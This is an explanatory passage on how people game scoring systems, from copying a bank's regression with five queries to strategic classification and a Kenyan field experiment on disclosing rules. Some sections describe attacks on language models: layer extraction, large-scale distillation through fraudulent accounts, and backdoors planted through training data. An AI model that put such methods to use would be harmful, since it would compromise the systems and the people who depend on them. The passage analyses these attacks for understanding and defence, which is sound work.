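The regression at Ana's bank has a starting value of 1.8 and four weights. Suppose the bank's website shows visitors their estimated probability of repayment, p. Ana can convert this to the score z = ln(p/(1 − p)). Her true details give 82.6%, or a z of 1.56. When she enters the same details with €1,000 more monthly income, the website shows 87.7%, or a z of 1.96, so the weight on income is 0.4 per €1,000. Three more queries, each changing one other input, give her the remaining weights. She can then subtract the weighted inputs from her original z to get the starting value, which completes her copy of the regression after five queries.

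If the website shows only approvals and refusals, she needs more queries, but she can still find a cut-off by repeatedly halving the range. For an income limit between €0 and €8,000, she tries €4,000, then €2,000 or €6,000, and so on. After thirteen answers, she knows the limit to within a euro. This method works just as well on rules that people wrote as on rules learned from data.

Copying learned models usually takes more queries. Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that a moderate number was enough to make close copies of linear models, decision trees and small neural networks, according to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026). In *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), Khouna, Ferry and Vidal copied decision trees and random forests exactly, using explanations like those a lender might give, such as "we would have approved you if your card balance had been €1,000 lower".

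Their program submits an invented applicant from the middle of the range of possible applicants and receives the smallest change that would reverse the decision. It divides the range at the point where the decision reverses and repeats the process in each part until no change there can reverse a decision. The bands in Ana's points table divide applicants into 24 groups, and by the researchers' worst-case formula, copying it would take at most 47 queries. Each additional input can multiply that number, so copying a large ensemble could in theory take an impossibly large number of queries. In tests on criminal reoffending data, however, the number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest, probably because many of its trees were redundant.

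Khouna and colleagues assume that the attacker can ask about anyone and is always told the smallest change that would reverse the decision. A bank that explains one refusal at a time to real customers reveals much less.

Language models are far too large for an outsider to copy exactly in this way, though attackers can recover parts of them. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that Carlini and colleagues extracted one layer of some OpenAI models for less than $20 in queries. A more common method is distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers so that it behaves similarly.

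Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three rival AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The case shows the scale that copying can reach, but it isn't an example of gaming, because the companies wanted Claude's abilities rather than a favourable decision.

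*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains why copying on this scale is detectable. Each question may look innocent, but many requests together form a suspicious pattern. Ana's five questions would be too few to detect this way, so the simple regression is more exposed than the language model in this respect.

A copy of a system is mainly useful to someone who wants to game it because they can practise in private, as an insurer could with a copy of Franklin, the proposed Medicare score. Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who trained a model to imitate an email filter made by the security company Proofpoint, then used what they learned from the copy to get past the real filter.

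### What real attackers do

Many of these experiments give the attacker the model's gradients or thousands of free queries. But when Apruzzese and colleagues worked with people in industry for "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (2023), they could not identify anyone who had used gradients in a real attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

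Vassilev and colleagues recount a case involving a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The detector had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain, and 100 of these turned out to be adversarial examples. The phishers had used simple methods that require no knowledge of neural networks, such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published lists of real-world attacks and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice, sometimes against working commercial systems. These cases show that an attack is possible, but not that criminals would attempt it.

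The criminals described in the NIST taxonomy used cruder methods. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a company that checks identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks. People wore masks, held up photos or videos of others, or used deepfakes, often to claim unemployment benefits. Prosecutors later accused a New Jersey man of getting fake driving licences past the system as part of a $2.5 million fraud while wearing various wigs, a disguise that might also fool a human clerk.

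Most real poisoning attacks have relied on submitting large amounts of data. Spammers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Other attackers submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspicious files, which caused it to misclassify that family. Both systems kept learning from new data, so outsiders could influence them without breaking in. None of the real poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues list involved a hidden trigger.

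More recent work gives little reason to think that evasion has changed. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks remain impractical against network intrusion detectors, because outsiders can't see the gradients and normally can't query the detectors either. It also states that no real intruder has been caught using gradients, but this claim comes from Apruzzese and colleagues, not from a new search for incidents. In real résumés from the past few years, hidden keywords were far more common than hidden instructions to a language model.

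The absence of gradients is only partly reassuring. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best, as the firewall and malware experiments did. Lists of incidents also contain only the attacks that somebody noticed, and a carefully calculated change may go unnoticed where a blurred image would be easy to recognise as a disguise. Attackers may have stuck to crude tricks because those still work, in which case better detectors would give them a reason to try more sophisticated ones.

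Copying is the exception. Anthropic's three cases involved well-funded companies with expert staff, and the reward was a better product. Someone who wants one loan or one exam pass has much less reason to spend money on an elaborate attack. An insurer that could raise payments for millions of members would have more reason to do so.

### Which weaknesses does learning remove?

Systems that learn from data are also less vulnerable to some older attacks. Learned detectors such as AMIDES catch many reworded attacks that exact-match rules miss, though not every kind of rewording. Language-model graders are often harder to fool with a list of keywords than graders that count keywords.

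A learned model can also discount an input that doesn't fit the rest of the file, such as a high reported income when the account receives small deposits. Someone trying to cheat then has to make several inputs consistent, which is usually harder.

In the table, "reduced" marks a weakness that learning makes less serious without eliminating it.

| Attack or weakness | Without a learned model | With a learned model | Verdict |
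| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial examples | One euro can carry an applicant past a cut-off, and many small changes add up in a linear score | Small changes still add up, often across many more inputs | Already present |
| Data poisoning | A false blocklist entry affects one case, while false records shift a regression's weights | A few hundred documents can teach a language model a hidden response | Changed in form |
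| Planting a backdoor | Somebody with access to the software writes a hidden condition | Somebody with access only to the training data can plant one | Changed in form |
| Hiding a backdoor from an inspector who has the whole system | A reader can find the odd rule or weight | For some models, no efficient test can find it | New |
| Copying by queries | Five probabilities can reveal a regression, and 13 answers a cut-off | Exact copies of tree ensembles are possible, and distillation copies abilities | Already present |
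| Rewording to avoid an exact match | Works until somebody writes a new rule | Works less often, depending on the kind of rewording | Reduced |
| Lists of keywords | Can earn full marks | Often fail, though they have fooled some language models | Reduced |
| Changing one input on its own | Earns the same points whatever the other inputs are | May earn less if it doesn't fit the other inputs | Reduced |

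## Does secrecy or complexity make a system harder to game?

Secrecy makes a system harder to game until people work out the rule, and complexity helps mainly by delaying that. Neither protects much against someone who can copy the system, as Ana could copy her bank's regression with five questions. A designer can instead assume that people will learn the rule, and choose weights that still work when they do. In a field experiment in Kenya, telling people exactly how a rule scored them raised its typical error by 23%. Training the rules to account for gaming reduced that increase to about 9%.

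### How far people move their inputs

Researchers call the theory of this problem strategic classification, after the title of a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and three colleagues. A decision maker publishes a rule, and people change their inputs if the better decision is worth the effort or expense. The decision maker then judges the rule by how well it works on the changed inputs. Hardt and his colleagues proved that finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it quickly for large problems. They did find a fast method that works under certain assumptions about how hard inputs are to change.

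*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) uses a simple model in which the score is a weighted sum of the inputs and the cost of changing an input rises with the square of the change. If b is the list of weights, C is the matrix of costs and d is the list of changes a person makes, she gains b′d at a cost of ½d′Cd, so her best choice is d = C⁻¹b. When changing one input doesn't affect the cost of changing another, her best change to each input is its weight divided by its cost.

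Suppose a person can change two inputs to her score, with weights of 2 and 1 and costs of 4 and 1. Changing the first input by d raises her score by 2d and costs ½ × 4 × d². She stops at d = 0.5, where a further small change would cost as much as it adds to her score. By the same reasoning, she changes the second input by 1. Her score rises by 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2, at a total cost of 1. The second input moves twice as far as the first, despite having half the weight, because its cost is a quarter as large. Without the ½ in the cost formula, both inputs would move only half as far.

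If the second weight is halved to 0.5, people move the second input by 0.5 instead of 1. This adds 0.25 to the score instead of 1, so the total rise is 1.25. Halving a weight cuts the gain from gaming that input to a quarter, because people change the input less and each unit of change adds less to the score. But honest differences in the input also count for less.

The formula is the same whether a person set the weights or a regression estimated them. But it doesn't fit the bank's points table, because points awarded in steps give people a reason to do just enough to reach the next step.

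### Unequal ability to game

If everyone had the same costs, every score in this example would rise by 2. The decision maker could raise the cut-off by 2 and make the same decisions as before, so everyone would have spent 1 for nothing. Anyone who refused to game would be 2 points behind, much as Medicare's flat cut penalises insurers that report diagnoses accurately.

Scores become less accurate when some applicants find gaming easier than others. Suppose changing an input is as hard for Ana as assumed above, but half as hard for another applicant, Ben, perhaps because he has more free time or knows someone at the bank. His inputs move twice as far, so his score rises by 4 and hers by 2. If the bank raises its cut-off by 3, the average rise, Ana is 1 point worse off than if nobody had gamed and Ben is 1 point better off. The bank can't correct their scores individually because it doesn't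 know who finds gaming easy. If it halves the second weight, Ben's score rises by 2.5 and Ana's by 1.25, so his unfair advantage shrinks from 2 points to 1.25.

In 2019 Lily Hu, Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan found that when one group can game a system more easily than another, the decision maker's best rule wrongly accepts some members of the first group and wrongly rejects some members of the second.

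Gaming can occasionally make a rule more accurate when people differ in their ability to game it. If an employer wants people who are good with technology, and those people find it easiest to manipulate a technology-based score, gaming is evidence of the skill. The employer does best by putting more weight on the inputs that skilled people can manipulate. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) simulates this situation, and even an ordinary regression became more accurate once people gamed it. A lender could expect the same only if people who are good at gaming were also better at repaying.

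### Paying Kenyans to look like high earners

In 2018 an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had a small loan outstanding from a lender that scores applicants by how they use their phones. Some people game these scores. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a man who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm over several months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

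Björkegren and colleagues designed their experiment to resemble these loans. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, including calls, texts, apps and battery level. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people each week according to what it predicted about them, such as whether they had a high income. The average weekly payment was close to the size of a typical digital loan.

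The researchers first measured how easily people could change each behaviour. In some weeks participants received a flat payment, which showed how they normally used their phones. In others the app offered a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, or occasionally deducted money for it.

The table lists some of the estimated costs. The last column divides a reward of one cent per unit by the cost, using the formula from the theory.

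| Behaviour in a week | Estimated cost | Predicted change for one cent per unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Number of people who text you | 6.04 | 0.17 |
| Variation in texts sent from one weekday to another (standard deviation) | 28.15 | 0.04 |

People could change how many texts they sent more easily than how many calls they made, and they could make calls more easily than get others to call them. Complex behaviours were generally harder to change than simple ones. Some of the individual estimates are imprecise. For example, in a direct comparison, paying people a cent per text raised the number of texts by about 25 a week, with a standard error of 16.

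The last row of the table suggests why complexity helps. Somebody who usually sends the same number of texts every weekday could raise the standard deviation by one by sending two or three extra texts on a single day. People who would send 29 more texts for a cent each probably didn't do this because they hadn't worked out how, rather than because of the effort. The researchers classed measures based on standard deviations as hard to describe to participants. If so, the protection could disappear once somebody posted simple instructions online or wrote an app that sent the texts automatically.

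Participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability also found gaming about twice as easy as those at the 10th. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it only 9% easier on average, so most of the difference came from factors the researchers had not measured.

### What happened when people saw the rule

In the second stage, the researchers used these costs to train rules that accounted for gaming. An ordinary regression finds the weights that best fit people's normal behaviour. The new method tries different weights, calculates how much each person's inputs would change in response, and selects the weights that fit best after those changes. The researchers compared these rules with standard ones trained by LASSO, a form of regression that drops less useful inputs. They limited every rule to three inputs so that participants could read it on a small screen.

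For example, the standard rule for income paid 0.63 cents for each call made and 0.07 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The rule trained to account for gaming reduced the deduction for texts sent to 0.11 cents. It ignored texts received and deducted 0.12 cents for each text sent or received in the evening, a number people found somewhat harder to change. The formula predicts that a typical participant would send about 11 fewer texts a week under the standard rule, but only about three fewer under the rule trained to account for gaming.

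The app randomly assigned each participant a characteristic to imitate and one of the two kinds of rule. Some participants learned only that they could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. Others saw the full rule and a calculator for trying out different behaviour.

People who didn't know the rule were poor at guessing it. Across all the rules, only 38.5% of their estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with about 75% among people who saw the rule.

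The next table shows the typical error, measured as the root mean squared difference between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them based on their true characteristics.

| | Rule kept secret | Rule disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard rules | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Rules trained to expect gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rules raised the error by 23%. Disclosing rules trained to expect gaming instead raised the error by 9.3% over the secret standard rules, or by about 11% over the new rules when kept secret. On participants' normal behaviour, when they had no reason to game, the new rules did slightly worse, with an error of $3.74 compared with $3.66 for the standard rules.

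These percentages differ between versions of the paper, although every version analyses the same experiment. Björkegren and colleagues reported 23% and about 8% in 2020. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight reported 17% and 6% in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023). The online appendix from August 2026 has the same error figures as the 2025 version.

The averages also combine very different results for different characteristics. For income alone, disclosure raised the standard rule's error by less than 4%, and the new rule's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. The 2023 version found a 3% increase for income and intelligence together. Other characteristics must have produced most of the loss, and some of these were close to direct measures of phone use, such as the number of texts a person sent in the first week. The researchers chose characteristics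 partly because the two methods gave different rules for them. They acknowledge that this favours rules sensitive to gaming, so 23% may be higher than the loss for a typical rule.

A further check leaves the effect of disclosure less certain. Some participants had already been rewarded for the same behaviours in the first stage, which might have taught them how to respond. When Björkegren and colleagues excluded them, the rules trained to account for gaming still did better than the standard rules. But the standard rules had an error of $5.12 when secret and $4.68 when disclosed, so disclosure no longer appeared to do any harm. The $5.12 estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error of $0.45.

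The income rule in the experiment also had little accuracy to lose, because normal phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income. A lender with a better model might lose more when people game it.

All the rules were simple learned models, since LASSO chose both the inputs and the weights. The researchers didn't test a hand-written rule or a large ensemble of trees, so the results don't show whether disclosure would have harmed a bank's old points table more or less. They do show that two learned rules for the same task can differ in how well they withstand gaming, and that a designer can improve a rule by measuring what people can change.

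Rough estimates of those costs, made without a large experiment, may be enough to help a designer avoid the most easily gamed rules. The researchers also asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to guess how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. Most thought gaming would be easier than it was, and their guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, rules trained on the guesses still did substantially better for income, but slightly worse for intelligence.

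### The case for secrecy

The Kenyan results support secrecy in the short term, because people who had to guess the rule often guessed wrong. Uncertainty can also discourage people who dislike risk. Such a person may make ten extra calls if she is sure they will get her a loan, but probably won't bother if she thinks they are as likely to hurt her chances as to help. But uncertainty alone would not deter someone who cares only about the average gain, if her guess about the weights was right on average.

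The experiment's conditions favoured secrecy. Participants had a week to respond to each rule, and the researchers never gave anyone a secret rule for a characteristic after disclosing one for it. They also designed the study to limit learning from others, and only 3% of participants' phone communication was with one another. Real borrowers can compare results for months, pay someone for advice or experiment systematically, as the man with 30 SIM cards did.

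A secret rule can also fail suddenly. It may produce good results for years until somebody publishes it and gaming surges, by which time many decisions depend on it. Attacks on PhotoDNA, for instance, became much faster once its design was public. Training a rule on the assumption that people will game it gives some protection, even if the designer intends to keep it secret.

Complete secrecy may not be legal. EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" behind some automated decisions. A loan applicant who doesn't know which inputs matter also can't tell whether the lender used a wrong figure or which real improvement would help her.

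### How much can people game after disclosure?

In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue that governments and companies exaggerate the danger of disclosing how decision-making algorithms work. They say people can game these algorithms only in a narrow range of situations, even when they know a lot about them. Whether gaming is possible depends on how closely the proxies an algorithm uses are tied to the factors that should determine the decision, how easily people can alter those proxies, and whether altering them leads to wrong decisions.

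Ana's loan application illustrates these conditions. The bank could safely disclose the weight on missed payments, which she can't change. Disclosing the weight on her card balance is riskier, because she might lower the balance for a week with money borrowed from her brother instead of paying off the debt. A bank that discloses nothing because some inputs are easy to game keeps more secret than it needs to.

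In the theory of strategic classification, disclosure also does little harm when everyone can shift an input by about the same amount, because the bank can adjust its cut-off and keep its decisions the same.

Cofone and Strandburg conclude that it is often possible to disclose information in ways that benefit society, and the small loss of accuracy for income in Kenya fits that view. But we can learn little about how much damage gaming does by counting the situations in which it is possible. The Colombian officials who learned the formula also entered the answers, so they could easily alter every input, and manipulation continued even after the government made the formula secret. Before publishing a rule, a designer needs to ask who supplies each input as well as what the applicant can change.

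### Why an extra branch can be a weakness

One alternative to secrecy is to drop every input that people can easily change, as Medicare's V28 revision partly did. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with their Kenyan data and found that it made rules harder to game but discarded useful information. Their own method did better because it could keep a gameable input but give it less weight.

More complex models can use information that a simple sum leaves out, but their extra detail can give people new ways to game them. Björkegren and colleagues illustrate this with decision trees, and the following invented example has the same structure.

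An employer has records of 100 past applicants. All 50 with good grades were suitable for the job. Of the 50 with poor grades, only five were suitable, and those five happened to mention "leadership" on their résumés. A decision tree trained on these records accepts anyone with good grades or a mention of leadership. It makes no mistakes on the old records, while a simpler tree based only on grades makes five.

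Once applicants learn the rule, everyone with poor grades adds the word. The first tree then accepts all 100 people, 45 of them wrongly, while the simpler tree still makes only five mistakes. The extra branch avoids those five mistakes but allows the 45 wrong acceptances. A training method that accounts for gaming would leave the branch out.

This example is deliberately extreme, because adding the word takes no effort and everyone learns about it. In a forest of several hundred trees, one word would usually have a smaller effect and be harder for applicants to identify. The 2023 paper nevertheless argues that the sharp jumps common in machine-learning models may be undesirable when people can manipulate the inputs, because anyone near a jump can gain a lot from a small change.

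Complexity may also matter less than it seems, because people don't need to understand a whole model to game it. They often respond to complicated rules with simple approximations, such as "more calls are better". Björkegren and colleagues suggest that making a rule robust to these approximations may be enough. That seems plausible for individual borrowers, but an insurer or a criminal group could pay for software that searches the actual model for ways to game it.

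### Why retraining may never settle

Most companies combine secrecy with regular retraining on recent data, so that inputs people have started to game get less weight. But people then stop gaming those inputs, so the inputs begin to look reliable again.

This cycle can occur with a single input. Suppose the input measures the desired quality perfectly before anyone games it, and has a variance of 1. When the rule gives the input a weight of b, each person raises it by b times their gaming ability, which has a variance of 10 and is unrelated to the quality. If the bank fits a regression to the gamed data, the new weight will be 1/(1 + 10b²).

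The bank starts with ungamed data and gives the input a weight of 1. People then game the input so much that it mostly reflects gaming ability, and refitting lowers the weight to 0.09. Hardly anyone games the input at that weight, so the next regression raises it to 0.92. The swings shrink a little but never stop, and the weight ends up alternating between 0.89 and 0.11.

The table shows the average squared error after people have responded to each weight. The rule's constant already corrects for the average amount of gaming.

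| Rule | Weight | Error after people respond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore the input | 0 | 1.00 |
| Retraining, high rounds | 0.89 | 6.21 |
| Retraining, low rounds | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| Weight that retraining would leave unchanged | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Best weight to commit to | 0.32 | 0.57 |

If the bank happened to reach a weight of 0.39, refitting would give 0.39 again. A weight of 0.32 is more accurate because lowering the weight also reduces gaming, which an ordinary regression doesn't take into account. But refitting at 0.32 would give 0.49, and the bank would have to reject that result to avoid starting the swings again.

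In *Improving Information*, the economists Frankel and Kartik compare a rule that is the best response to current data with one that the designer commits to in advance. They find that the committed rule should be flatter, putting less weight on data people can manipulate. A search engine or a government might be able to commit to such a rule. In a competitive market such as lending, companies tend to use whatever weights work best on current data, so a flatter rule might require government policy or an agreement between lenders.

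Retraining does settle in some cases. If gaming ability in the example had a variance of 1 instead of 10, the weight would converge to about 0.68. Björkegren and colleagues found that both outcomes are possible in theory, and they illustrate the failure to settle with a simulation of three inputs. An ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people responded to it. After 1,000 rounds of retraining, the error was still switching between about 8,400 and 1,100, while a rule trained to account for gaming had an error of 6.9. The researchers chose costs that would make gaming very harmful, so these figures are not a forecast for a real lender.

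Simulations based on the costs measured in Kenya produced less extreme results. After about four rounds, retraining did nearly as well as the rules designed to account for gaming, but its performance then declined. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the retrained rule eventually did worse than the original rule had without retraining. In the three-input simulation, fitting the model to all past data instead of only the latest round made the swings smaller, but the model still took several rounds to stabilise and remained less accurate.

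In practice, retraining is also slow, because the designer learns about gaming only after decisions have gone wrong. A lender must wait for borrowers to default, and Björkegren and colleagues note that a social media platform may take years to discover that foreign groups have manipulated its rankings. Pearson could update its detector of memorised essays more quickly, but test takers kept switching to new templates. A designer who records how people respond to each version can use those records to estimate manipulation costs and adjust how much gaming to allow for in the next version.
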